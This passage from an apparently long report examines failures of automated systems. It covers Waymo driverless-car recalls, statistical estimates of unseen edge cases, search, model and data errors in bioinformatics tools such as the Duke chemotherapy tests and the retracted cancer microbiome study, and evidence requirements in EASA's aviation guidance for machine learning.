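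California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed another recall for closed lanes, and the recall still had no final remedy at the end of the month.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Zhang and colleagues distinguish between the condition that triggers a wrong action and the surroundings that make it harmful. For example, a car that enters a closed lane hurts nobody if the lane is empty but can kill if a road crew is working there.

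Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. The cars share software, so if one car mishandles a road layout, every other car that reaches it before the company reacts can make the same mistake.

The other recall filed on 19 November followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and then it failed to stay stopped. A test with a clearly visible officer could have missed this failure, which depended on a sequence of events. Waymo had already finished the software update on 6 November.

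A simpler failure, in how a car responded to a hazard it had detected, led to a recall for flooded roads. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Just over two weeks earlier, another Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water, Traffic Technology Today reports. Waymo's interim fix was to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding.

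In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into the crash, which none of these recalls concerned. Driving instructors warn about this danger, but listing it in advance doesn't guarantee that a driverless car or a human driver can stop in time.

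### Ordinary categories and new variants

Three questions help show what a list could have done in these cases. The answers in the table are judgements, and those in the middle column are the least certain because nobody ran the relevant tests.

| Failure | Was the situation familiar? | Would a listed test have caught it? | Did the fix hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Yes | Probably, with a pedestrian pushing a bicycle | Little evidence |
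| Tesla, 2019 | Yes, from the 2016 crash | Yes | The changes after 2016 did not prevent it |
| Cruise, 2023 | Only in part | Probably not, but a rule for all impacts might have | Little evidence |
| Waymo, school buses | Yes | Yes for the August fault, less likely for the rest | Not fully |
| Waymo, flooded roads | Yes | Yes | Interim fix only |
| Waymo, work zones | Yes | For some layouts | No |
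| Waymo, officer's signals | Yes | Only if the officer went out of view | Too early to tell |

Uber's crash, the work zones and the officer's signals fit well with the idea that the category of situation was ordinary and only the variant was new. Tesla's second crash doesn't fit, because its variant was not new. The flooded road was not an unusual variant either, since the car detected the water and still drove in. The August school bus fault came from a software change, not a change on the road.

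Regulators' records may also overstate how common ordinary categories are. A company is more likely to issue a recall when a failure repeats, and repeated failures usually come from common situations. Many unrelated, unexpected failures might lead to no recall. In hindsight, almost any accident also fits a familiar category if the category is broad enough, and even the Cruise accident would fit under "car hits pedestrian".

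A list still helps testers decide where to search, although they can't use it to find the situations it leaves out. Once "closed freeway lane" is on the list, they can vary the signs, cones, lighting and traffic, and use adaptive stress testing to look for the layouts most likely to cause trouble.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A developer can estimate how often new kinds of event will appear, even without knowing what they are. The Good-Turing rule, which comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, puts the rate of new kinds at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the distance driven. If a company's cars drive a million miles and meet 40 kinds of event exactly once each, they should expect to meet a new kind about every 25,000 miles.

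The rule works because the kinds of event met exactly once are a good guide to the kinds not yet met. Suppose one kind of event happens at random r times per mile, where r is very small. In n miles, the chance of not meeting it is e^(−rn), and the chance of meeting it exactly once is rn × e^(−rn). The chance of meeting it for the first time in the next mile is about r × e^(−rn), which is the chance of meeting it exactly once in n miles, divided by n. Adding up these chances for all kinds gives the rule, without needing to know how many kinds there are or how common each one is.

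The count of 40 could easily have been 28 or 52 by chance, so a new kind would appear once every 19,000 to 36,000 miles. A fleet the size of Waymo's, which drives more than half a million miles a day, would meet about 20 new kinds on the first day. The rate would then fall as the cars met more of them.

The estimate's weakness is that it depends on how engineers define a "kind" of event. If they file all 24 of Waymo's closed-lane events under "work zone", that kind has appeared 24 times and adds nothing to the estimate. If they file each layout separately, many layouts may have appeared only once, which would raise the estimate. Broad categories make a system that fails on variants look safer than it is, but if the categories are too narrow, every event is new and the estimate is of little use.

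The formula also assumes that events happen independently. Seven cars that enter the same closed lanes on one day may be closer to one event than seven. Counting them separately makes a rare kind of event look common and the estimate too low. A new city or software release can produce new kinds at a rate that the old record doesn't reflect. The formula also doesn't distinguish between harmless and deadly events, so developers need a separate estimate for the dangerous ones.

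### A heavy tail of surprises

Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer, argues that cars keep encountering rare events because, although each one is unlikely, the number of possible ones is practically endless. Statisticians say such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that its rare values together make up a large share of the total.

Two imaginary worlds show why this matters. In both, a car meets a surprise every 1,000 miles on average, and engineers fix every kind of surprise perfectly once it has appeared:

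| | 1,000 kinds, each once in a million miles | A million kinds, each once in a billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises at the start | One per 1,000 miles | One per 1,000 miles |
| Kinds met in 10 million miles | Almost all 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| Surprises after all those fixes | One per 22 million miles | One per 1,010 miles |

In the second world, engineers make about 10,000 fixes and the cars are barely any safer. They could detect this with the Good-Turing rule, because nearly all of the 10,000 kinds would have appeared only once. Companies can therefore test Koopman's claim on their own logs, but outsiders can't because they don't have access to them.

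Many of the surprises Koopman describes involve only ordinary things. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. The training data may contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs but too few examples of this combination. A surprise can also lie between familiar conditions, such as a damp road when the training data contains only dry and wet ones.

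Koopman also warns that retraining may not fix a problem even after engineers have found it. He cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. He tentatively attributes such failures to many companies' use of end-to-end learning, in which one learned system handles everything from sensor data to driving. If that system has learned a faulty behaviour, engineers may struggle to work out which new examples would remove it.

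His definition of an edge case is too broad, though. He counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, and says that every mistake a driverless car makes without an equipment defect must involve one. No mistake could therefore disprove his theory. The theory also fits the August school bus fault poorly, because Waymo traced that fault to a software change that interfered with an existing feature.

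Supporters of driverless cars can point to Waymo's low injury rate as evidence that surprises can have a heavy tail without injuries having one too. Koopman replies that "getting lucky doesn't scale", so a dangerous event is still a safety problem even when nobody gets hurt.

A car also doesn't need to recognise every surprise if it can respond safely to the ones it doesn't, by slowing down, stopping or asking a person for help. Koopman agrees that remote workers are essential for this, and sees their use as an admission that companies can't train for everything. But remote help works only if the car detects that it needs help and the worker understands the scene, has enough time and control to act, and gives the right answer. In Austin, the car asked for help in time but the worker gave the wrong answer.

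On a freeway, time is the bigger problem. Koopman thinks a remote worker may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers almost 600 metres in 20 seconds, so it may be deep inside a work zone before the worker answers. To avoid this, the car would have to detect early that something is wrong and slow down.

### The curse of rarity

Even a known danger can be hard for a driverless car to learn to handle, because so few recordings contain it. The engineers Henry Liu and Shuo Feng call this the "curse of rarity". Unlike the heavy tail, which concerns the number of different surprises, it can apply to a single familiar danger, such as a child running out from behind a parked car.

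If only one training example in a million contains a dangerous moment, a neural network has to learn how to handle such moments almost entirely from the few dangerous examples that happen to be in its data. Dangerous moments also differ in speed, distance, lighting and many other ways, so a few examples cover little of the possible variation.

Feng and colleagues' dense reinforcement learning is one answer, but it helps only with dangers the simulator can produce. If nobody has programmed the simulator to include police holding back traffic on a freeway, removing uneventful moments from the training data will not add that situation.

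Testers can also stage dangers on a track. A danger that a car meets once in a million miles on the road can occur there a hundred times a day, with a dummy in place of the child. Rarity is therefore much less of an obstacle to testing once somebody has listed the danger, but it is still difficult to choose which versions to stage. Waymo's process for expanding its service already includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, as Paoletto reports, but its cars still drove into closed lanes.

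## Does the error lie in the search, the model or the data? Evidence from bioinformatics

The best-documented failures in bioinformatics came from faulty data or faulty models, and a more thorough search would not have prevented most of them. Incomplete search also causes errors, most clearly in protein design, but the studies that measured those errors document no harm to patients.

Mistakes in biological analysis can affect patients in ways other than a missed diagnosis. A faulty test for choosing between chemotherapy drugs may lead a doctor to pick the one that won't work. A wrong prediction of how a molecule fits a protein can waste years of drug research, although researchers normally test such predictions in the laboratory before any patient is affected.

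A search error occurs when a program misses an answer that its scoring rule ranks above the one it returns. In a model error, the program finds the top-ranked answer, but the rule is wrong. In a data error, the program works from wrong inputs, such as mislabelled samples. Researchers can sometimes tell a search error from the other two by running an exact search with the same rule and data. If the exact search returns the same wrong answer, the error came from the model or the data.

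### How a shortcut misses a match

Programs that search for similar DNA sequences often save time by first looking for a "word", a short run of letters that two sequences share exactly. They compare the sequences in full only where they find one. This heuristic is not learned from data.

Suppose the program requires a shared word of 11 letters, and two sequences of 110 letters differ at every eleventh letter. They agree at 100 of 110 positions, so they are 91% identical. But the longest run of matching letters is ten, so the program finds no shared word where the sequences line up, and it skips the pair. A full alignment would find the match because it covers every way of lining up the two sequences, including with gaps. It fills in a table with one cell for each pair of positions, or 12,100 cells here. Comparing the same 110 letters with a human genome of 3 billion letters would require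 330 billion cells, and a laboratory may have hundreds of millions of fragments to place.

Evenly spaced differences are the worst case. If the differences fall at random, some runs between them are longer, and almost every pair of this length that is 91% identical shares a word. For sequences of 100 letters that are 75% identical, about a third of pairs share no word. The shortcut is therefore more likely to miss distant relatives, such as versions of a gene in two species, than to misplace a patient's DNA, which differs from the reference genome at only about one letter in a thousand.

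Some programs require longer exact matches than others. *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) explains that Kraken, which identifies the species a DNA fragment came from, needs an exact match of at least 31 letters. A fragment that differed from a known genome at every 31st letter would be 97% identical to it, but Kraken would find no match.

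### Exact and random search in protein design

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. To design one, researchers often fix the shape of the chain's backbone and look for the amino acids that would make it most stable. At each position, the program chooses one of 20 amino acids and one of the common orientations of that amino acid's side chain. An energy function scores the result, and lower energy means a more stable protein:

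E = E₀ + Σ E(i) + Σ E(i, j)

E₀ is the energy of the fixed backbone. The first sum has a term for the choice at each position, and the second has a term for each pair of positions. The pair terms make the problem hard because the best choice at one position depends on the choices at others. The energy function is partly statistical, since researchers tune its weights using natural proteins.

The widely used program Rosetta searches by simulated annealing, a heuristic that makes random changes to a design. It keeps changes that lower the energy and sometimes accepts one that raises it, to avoid getting stuck. The exact alternative is branch and bound, which fixes one position at a time and calculates a lower bound on the energy of the finished design. Suppose the best design so far has an energy of −200, and the choices at the first three positions rule out anything below −195. The search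 can then skip every design that begins with those three choices. Once it has explored or skipped every design, the best one it has found is the proven optimum.

*Guaranteed Discrete Energy Optimization on Large Protein Design Problems* (Simoncini, Allouche and colleagues, 2015) compared the two methods on 107 proteins of 50 to 100 amino acids, redesigning almost every position. The largest problem solved exactly had 10²³⁴ possible designs.

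| | Exact search | Random search (1,000 runs per protein) |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins for which it found the optimum | 98 of 107 | 13 of those 98 |
| Proof that the design is optimal | Yes | No |
| Total time on the 13 proteins that both solved | 36 hours | More than 90 hours |

Exact search was allowed up to 100 hours per protein, but it solved more than 80% of the 98 proteins in under three hours. The best designs from random search differed from the optimum at about 8% of positions on average, and at 30% in the worst case. More runs helped little. For one hard protein, Simoncini and colleagues ran the random search a million times and still did not reach the optimum. By an optimistic extrapolation, reaching it would have taken 18 million runs and more than 20 years of processor time.

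A design that misses the optimum may still be good. For 92 of the proteins, the researchers listed every design within 0.2 energy units of the optimum and found between 8 and 6,527 different sequences per protein. Since the energy function is only approximate, any of these might work as well in practice. But random search did not always get within 0.2 units, and for one protein its best design was almost 2 units from the optimum.

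### When a failure can be blamed on the model

Exact search is most useful after a design has failed. If a design from a random search doesn't fold properly in the laboratory, the energy function may be wrong, or the search may have missed a better design. *Novel, provable algorithms for efficient ensemble-based computational protein design*, by developers of the exact design program OSPREY, argues that this uncertainty makes errors very difficult to trace with random methods. If a design fails after an exact search has proved it optimal for the energy function, researchers can rule out the search as the cause.

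Simoncini and colleagues' results include an example. They counted the electrically charged amino acids in 92 proteins and in the designs for them:

| | Charged amino acids | Excess over natural proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Natural proteins | 1,795 | |
| Average random design | 1,818 | 1% |
| Best random design for each protein | 1,996 | 11% |
| Proven optimum | 2,097 | 17% |

The energy function favours charged amino acids too strongly, but random search hid part of this bias because it failed to find the designs that the function scored best. Natural proteins are an imperfect standard, because evolution selects for more than stability. Even so, the last row is more useful than the second for correcting the energy function.

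Even when the search is exact, the error can lie in any of the simplifications the model makes to allow exact search. According to the review *Protein Design by Provable Algorithms*, the standard side-chain orientations often make atoms clash where a small rotation would separate them. Programs that allow rotations of up to nine degrees often find a different, more realistic sequence. Rotating the side chains after the search doesn't help, because the program has already chosen the sequence. *Protein Design with Deep Learning* describes a deeper problem, which is that the best sequence for a target shape may be more stable in another shape and fold into that instead. Even a complete search can't detect this if it keeps the backbone fixed.

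A more detailed model is not always a better guide either. In *A critical analysis of computational protein design with sparse residue interaction graphs*, Jain, Jou and colleagues (2017) found exact optima under two versions of an energy function, a full one and a simpler one that ignored pairs of amino acids that were far apart. They compared the results with laboratory measurements of heat stability for six proteins. The two optima differed at 13 positions. The simpler version's optimum had the more stabilising amino acid at seven and the full version's at six, about what chance would produce. Both searches were exact, so more searching could not have settled which version to trust.

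### A reference genome with the same genes twice

Variant callers compare patients' DNA with a reference genome, so an error in the reference can affect every patient whose DNA is analysed with it. GRCh38, a version of the human reference released in 2013, contains such an error. Its curators added a piece of DNA in the wrong place, which gave chromosome 21 a second copy of a stretch of about 150,000 letters. *Failure to Detect Mutations in U2AF1* (Miller, Walker and colleagues, 2022) found that the two copies are 99% identical.

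Many fragments from this stretch fit both copies equally well. The alignment program, which places each fragment on the reference, gives them a quality score of zero, and variant callers usually ignore or discount them. Real variants then go unreported, without any error message. The fault was in neither the alignment program, which was a heuristic, nor the callers, which were mostly statistical.

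Wagner, Olson and colleagues (2022), in *Curated variation benchmarks for challenging medically-relevant autosomal genes*, measured how false copies on chromosome 21 of the standard reference genome affect the detection of variants in three genes: CBS, CRYAA and KCNE1. They used one person's genome as the correct answer, after reconstructing the copies inherited from each parent separately. With the standard reference, a commonly used set of programs found 8% of the variants in these genes. After the researchers masked the false copies by replacing their letters with N, for "unknown", the same programs found 100%, without making more errors elsewhere in the genome.

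Faults in the CBS gene cause homocystinuria, a disorder that can lead to blood clots, skeletal abnormalities and intellectual disability. Newborn screening detects most cases without reading the gene, so the missing variants would matter mainly for confirming a diagnosis and advising the family.

Miller and colleagues found the same problem in U2AF1, a gene that is often mutated in some blood cancers. They took stored data from five leukaemia patients with known U2AF1 mutations. Their programs detected none of the five mutations with the standard reference and all five with the masked reference.

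The first hint had come from a different group of patients, 38 people with bone marrow disease. Only two seemed to have a U2AF1 mutation, when the researchers expected nearly four. A shortfall that small could easily be chance. The low number of usable fragments was a clearer sign, with a median of 0.3 per position across the coding parts of the gene. After masking, the median was 1,195, and the researchers found a mutation in a third patient.

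A complete search for each fragment's best position would not have solved this, because it would have found two equally good positions. Searching the whole reference for near-duplicates would have flagged the false copies, but also many real ones. For example, SMN1 and SMN2 are separate genes that differ at about eight of 28,000 letters, and faults in SMN1 cause spinal muscular atrophy. DNA from actual people is needed to show which duplicates are real.

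Simpler checks would have revealed the problem. A laboratory that counted the usable fragments at each position would have noticed that parts of U2AF1 had none. Because the previous reference, GRCh37, did not have this duplicate, rerunning a few old samples after the update would also have revealed it.

Going back to the old reference is not a general solution, because it has other faults. It lacks a cluster of copies of the U2 gene, so fragments from that cluster align to a similar sequence on another chromosome. *PanCancer analysis of somatic mutations in repetitive regions reveals recurrent mutations* reports that once researchers allowed for this, U2 was the most frequently mutated gene in 57 samples of a type of lymphoma.

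The errors are widespread enough to distort public databases. *FixItFelix*, which provides a corrected version of GRCh38, lists 33 affected protein-coding genes, 12 of them medically relevant. An earlier analysis of the 1000 Genomes Project, a large public collection of human genomes, reported 221 variants in the gene CBS. *Comprehensive and accurate genome analysis at scale using DRAGEN accelerated algorithms* reports 1,297, using a program that compares each fragment with many genomes instead of one.

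Wagner and colleagues' work also shows that the choice of test cases can make a learned tool look more accurate than it is. Earlier benchmarks left out much of the most repetitive DNA. The neural network DeepVariant found 99.5% of insertions and deletions longer than 15 letters on one of those benchmarks, but 84.9% on the new benchmark of 273 difficult genes.

### Cancer tests with reversed labels

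From 2007 to 2010, researchers at Duke University ran trials in which statistical AI helped choose chemotherapy for cancer patients. They had built a test for each drug in three steps:

1. Take tumour cells grown in the laboratory, and pick the types that are most sensitive and most resistant to the drug.
2. Find the genes whose activity differs most between the two groups.
3. Fit a model to the activity of those genes, and use it to predict whether a patient's tumour will respond.

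The published papers did not describe the work well enough for anyone to repeat it. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, therefore reconstructed it from the data and results, and found a series of simple mistakes:

| Drug | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Doxorubicin | "Sensitive" and "resistant" reversed in the training data; only 84 of 122 test samples distinct, some of them labelled both ways |
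| Cisplatin | Gene list shifted by one row; four entries that the software did not produce |
| Pemetrexed | Gene list shifted by one row; "sensitive" and "resistant" reversed |
| Temozolomide | Published figure belonged to cisplatin |

The four extra entries for cisplatin included two DNA repair genes that the Duke researchers had cited as a biological reason to trust the test. Two of the entries came from a type of chip that nobody had used to collect the data.

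In another study, the researchers reported that their test for predicting response to the drug cyclophosphamide had an area under the curve of 0.943. This is the probability that the test gives a higher score to a patient who responds than to one who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Baggerly and Coombes's best reconstruction gave 0.348.

A test trained on reversed labels selects a drug for the patients whose tumours resist it. A more thorough search for predictive genes would have made the test worse, because a model that fits reversed labels better is wrong more consistently. These were mistakes in handling data, and they produced bad models.

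Baggerly and Coombes found one of the mistakes, the duplicate samples, with another kind of complete search. They compared every sample with every other, which takes only 7,381 comparisons for 122 samples. A simple count pointed to the reversed labels, because the study that had supplied the doxorubicin test samples listed 94 sensitive patients and 28 resistant ones, while the Duke paper had 23 sensitive and 99 resistant.

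These checks assume that the people who run them want to find mistakes. The Scientist's *More Oversight for Omics Tests* describes the statistical models as "faulty and fraudulent", so better tools for catching honest errors might not have been enough.

The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) reviewed the three trials that used the tests, one in breast cancer and two in lung cancer. The trials enrolled 127 of a planned 467 patients. The first lung cancer trial relied on the cisplatin test, although the researchers had reported no validation of it on lung tumours. They had also not finalised their models before measuring performance, which makes it easy to adjust a model until it seems to succeed.

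Baggerly and Coombes began asking the Duke researchers questions in November 2006, before any of the trials enrolled a patient. Duke did not suspend the trials until October 2009, and it restarted them in February 2010 after an external review. It suspended them again that July, the same month that more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists wrote to the director of the National Cancer Institute, as the Institute of Medicine recounts. The trials never resumed. Duke later contacted 162 researchers who had worked on 40 papers with one of the lead investigators, none of whom had called for a retraction before then. As with Tesla's second trailer crash, people knew about the problem but did not act in time.

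### Bacteria that were really human DNA

In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported that 32 of 33 types of cancer had a distinctive mix of microbes. They trained classifiers to recognise cancers from microbial DNA in tumours and blood, and most of the classifiers were 95 to 100% accurate. Gihawi and colleagues became suspicious because some of the classifiers relied on microbes known only from the sea, plants or extreme environments.

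They traced the results to two errors. The first was in the data. Poore and colleagues had removed the DNA fragments that matched the human reference genome, but an average of more than a million human fragments remained in each sample. They then used Kraken to compare the remaining fragments with a database of microbes. Many of the bacterial genomes in the database were drafts contaminated with human DNA, and the database did not include the human genome. Kraken therefore assigned human fragments to bacteria.

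Gihawi and colleagues recounted 156 bladder cancer samples with a cleaner database:

| Microbe | Average fragments per sample, original study | Average fragments per sample, recount |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

To confirm the cause, they compared one tumour sample with *Streptococcus* genomes alone, including drafts. Kraken reported 1.4 million matches, of which 98% were human. When the researchers added the human genome to the database, the count fell to about 11,000.

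The second error came from normalisation, a statistical adjustment meant to remove differences between laboratories. It gave some cancers a distinctive value even where there was nothing to measure. One virus was absent from all 79 samples of a cancer of the adrenal gland. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 had the value 3.078874655, while only 77 of the thousands of other samples had a value that low. A classifier could pick out most of the adrenal cancers from this one number, and the virus became its most important feature.

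Both searches worked as intended. Kraken found real matches to sequences in its database, and the training procedure found a real difference between the groups of numbers. A more exhaustive search of the same data would have found more such artefacts. A test with known answers would have been more useful. For example, the researchers could have trained a classifier only on microbes absent from almost every sample. If it did better than chance, something other than microbes must have distinguished the groups.

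The journal retracted the study in 2024. By then, at least a dozen other studies had used its counts, according to *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* reports a second retraction in 2025, of a paper on prognosis and drug response that built on the same approach. The original team defends its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, arguing in part that other researchers confirmed them in a separate, carefully decontaminated set of samples. Such evidence could support the general idea that tumours differ in their microbes, but it can't validate the original counts, which were thousands of times too high.

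### Have structure predictors learned physics?

Drug researchers increasingly use neural networks such as AlphaFold 3 to predict how a small molecule fits into a protein. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 ångströms (two ten-millionths of a millimetre) of its true position in 80.5% of cases. This rose to 93.2% when researchers specified which part of the protein to use, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. A network could achieve such a score by learning the forces between atoms or by reproducing similar examples from its training data.

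Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tried to separate these explanations. They made chemically and biologically plausible changes to the inputs, with predictable physical consequences. For instance, if a change removes whatever held a molecule in place, the molecule should no longer sit there. The predictions often departed from these physical expectations, which suggests that the networks had overfitted their training data.

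The 2026 benchmark *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* similarly found that predictions were more accurate the more a test case resembled the training data, whichever measure of success the researchers used. The benchmark also separates search errors from model errors. These programs generate several candidate positions and then rank them. In some failures, the right position was not among the candidates, so generating more might have helped. In others, the program had generated the right position but ranked a wrong one above it. Generating more candidates would not fix that, and might add more wrong positions that the program would rank above the right one.

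Imperfect predictions can still be useful. According to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, researchers searching for new drug-like molecules found about as many, and of about the same quality, with structures predicted by the earlier AlphaFold 2 as with structures measured in the laboratory. Wrong predictions are also fairly easy to catch, because chemists make and test the molecules, and the usual harm is wasted time and money.

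### A score for every possible variant

A missense variant changes one amino acid in a protein. It may be harmless or cause disease, and doctors often can't tell which. AlphaMissense, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts how likely a variant is to be harmful. Its developers have published scores for every possible single-letter missense variant in about 19,000 human genes, as *AlphaMissenseR* describes. The scores cover every input, as a complete search would, but they can still be wrong.

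The evidence on these programs' accuracy is encouraging but limited. In *Adaptation of ACMG/AMP Guidelines for Clinical Classification of BMPR2 Variants*, a study of a gene involved in high blood pressure in the lungs, AlphaMissense's classifications matched those of an expert panel on 12 of 15 variants. Three other programs each matched the panel on only five. With so few variants, AlphaMissense's true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

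The result also depends on how researchers measure accuracy. *Interpreting rare missense variants in ABCB4 using ACMG recommended in silico tools* cites a test on 1,500 variants in 42 related genes, in which AlphaMissense had an F1 score of 0.850 but a Matthews correlation of 0.646. Both measures have a maximum of 1. The F1 score ignores harmless variants that a program classifies correctly. If 70% of variants were harmful, a program that called every variant harmful would be useless to a doctor but would have an F1 score of 0.82. Its Matthews correlation would be zero.

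Most tests of AlphaMissense compare its predictions with ClinVar, a public database to which laboratories submit their own judgements of variants. *Benchmarking AlphaMissense against ClinVar for Diagnostic Interpretation of Missense Variants* warns that some entries rest on a single laboratory's report and that classifications change as evidence arrives. When AlphaMissense and ClinVar disagree, therefore, either could be wrong. For cancer, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that AlphaMissense does not predict whether a mutation drives a particular tumour, so a doctor who used its score for that purpose would be misapplying it.

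### What complete search would have prevented

The answers in the last column are judgements. "Complete search" there means a complete version of the tool's own search, with the same model and data.

| Failure | Type of tool | Main source of error | Would a complete search have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed match between similar sequences | Plain heuristic | Search | Yes |
| Missed optimum in protein design | Heuristic search, partly statistical energy function | Search | Yes, for 98 of 107 proteins |
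| Variants hidden by false duplicates | Heuristic alignment, mostly statistical callers | Data | No |
| Duke chemotherapy tests | Learned | Data handling, possibly fraud | No |
| Microbes in tumours | Heuristic matching, learned classifiers | Data and normalisation | No |
| Molecule placed wrongly in a protein | Learned | Search and model | Only if the right position was missing from the candidates |
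| Variant wrongly scored as harmful or harmless | Learned | Model | No |

Only the Duke tests demonstrably influenced patients' treatment, which makes them the most serious case here but does not establish that patients were injured. Baggerly and Coombes warned that the mistakes might be putting patients at risk, but they analysed data and predictions, not patients' outcomes. A useless test would have amounted to choosing between the drugs at random, while a reversed one would have steered patients towards the worse drug. Researchers would have to compare patients with similar patients who received the other drug to find out whether anyone was worse off, and three trials that stopped at 127 patients provide little data for that comparison.

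Standard programs using the faulty reference genome, GRCh38, missed real mutations in data from five leukaemia patients. An earlier analysis had already found these mutations. For the error to hurt someone, a clinic would have to use the faulty reference, miss a variant and treat the patient differently as a result. This may well have happened, because GRCh38 is widely used and U2AF1 mutations affect a patient's prognosis, but neither Miller and colleagues nor Wagner and colleagues reports a case. The harm from flawed protein designs, misplaced molecules and imaginary bacteria is even more hypothetical, and would consist mostly of wasted research and delayed treatments.

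## How much evidence to require before use, and what waiting costs

Aviation regulators require a great deal of evidence before use, while US federal rules for cars require very little. One reason is that flying is already much safer than driving. The National Academies put the risk of death on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight every day could expect a fatal accident about once in 25,000 years. A new system can save few lives there, so keeping it out does little harm. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, according to Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, so keeping a safer car off the road could lead to many deaths.

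### Covering every condition an aircraft may meet

In *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, says developers should check that their test data cover the whole operational design domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". It does not specify what level is necessary. One method it suggests is to divide the domain into boxes and count the test points in each, much as the German study of VerticalCAS did. Stefani and colleagues point out that engineers have no standard method for showing completeness, and EASA expects most cases to need a lot of expert judgement.

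Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. Suppose a kind of glare occurs on one landing in 100,000. A representative sample of 10,000 landings will miss it about nine times in ten. If testers add 100 landings with glare, their data will include it, but about 1,000 times too often. They then have to weight the results, as in importance sampling, or keep two sets of tests.

Under the guidance, tests of the trained model's performance should cover all pairs of parameters. This can be a much weaker requirement than covering the whole domain. In the earlier example with ten road conditions, six tests covered every pair but could miss a failure that occurred only when three conditions were combined.

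EASA also wants developers to put a limit on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error rate in development and in use. A classic formula from statistics gives the limit as

√[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the probability that the limit fails, and d measures how complicated a pattern this type of model can fit. With d at 10,000, a million examples and δ at 5%, the limit is 23 percentage points. A model with 1% errors in training could therefore have up to 24% in use. Getting the limit down to one point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA concedes that such limits are often too loose for large neural networks.

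Separate test data give a much tighter limit. By the formula from the camera landing study, about 15,000 independent test examples would show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. Collecting that many is feasible, but far more would be needed to show a failure rate of one in a billion.

The guidance describes mathematical proof as promising but so far limited to "local evaluations", meaning small regions around particular inputs. This is fair for image networks, but for small networks such as those for ACAS Xu, researchers have produced proofs that cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed.

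### From guidance to rules

EASA's guidance is not binding law. The agency published its first proposed rules on AI on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets general standards for AI systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA says the rules should maintain the current level of safety and eventually allow AI in other areas of aviation. Comments closed on 10 March 2026, according to EASA's list of consultations. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September the agency had still not published its responses.

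The proposal is the first of two stages, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). The second, which EASA planned for 2026, will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human may be far away or absent. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

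In a summary for a September conference, EASA (2026) said that it asks for evidence in proportion to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. If somebody fully and independently verifies everything an AI tool produces, the tool may not need formal qualification. This is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's argument for guards and has the same weakness, which is that it works only if the check can catch the tool's mistakes.

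Regulators also need an agreed way for developers to show that they meet the rules. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a standard for this in machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. The standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE now lists a target of 31 December 2026.

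The standard covers the whole process, from collecting data to installing the trained model in an aircraft. But its first version applies only to systems at assurance levels C and D, the lower two of the four levels that require formal assurance. Level A is for systems whose failure could be catastrophic. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA will not accept learned components at those levels at first. A neural network that told pilots how to avoid a collision would probably fall outside the standard. For now, regulators handle the most dangerous uses mainly by excluding them, so they don't have to decide how complete a search must be.

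The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual projects instead of general rules. One was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function so that the company and the FAA could work out what evidence to use without exposing flights to much risk. They agreed on a method, which the FAA recorded in an "issue paper", its usual way of settling new questions case by case.

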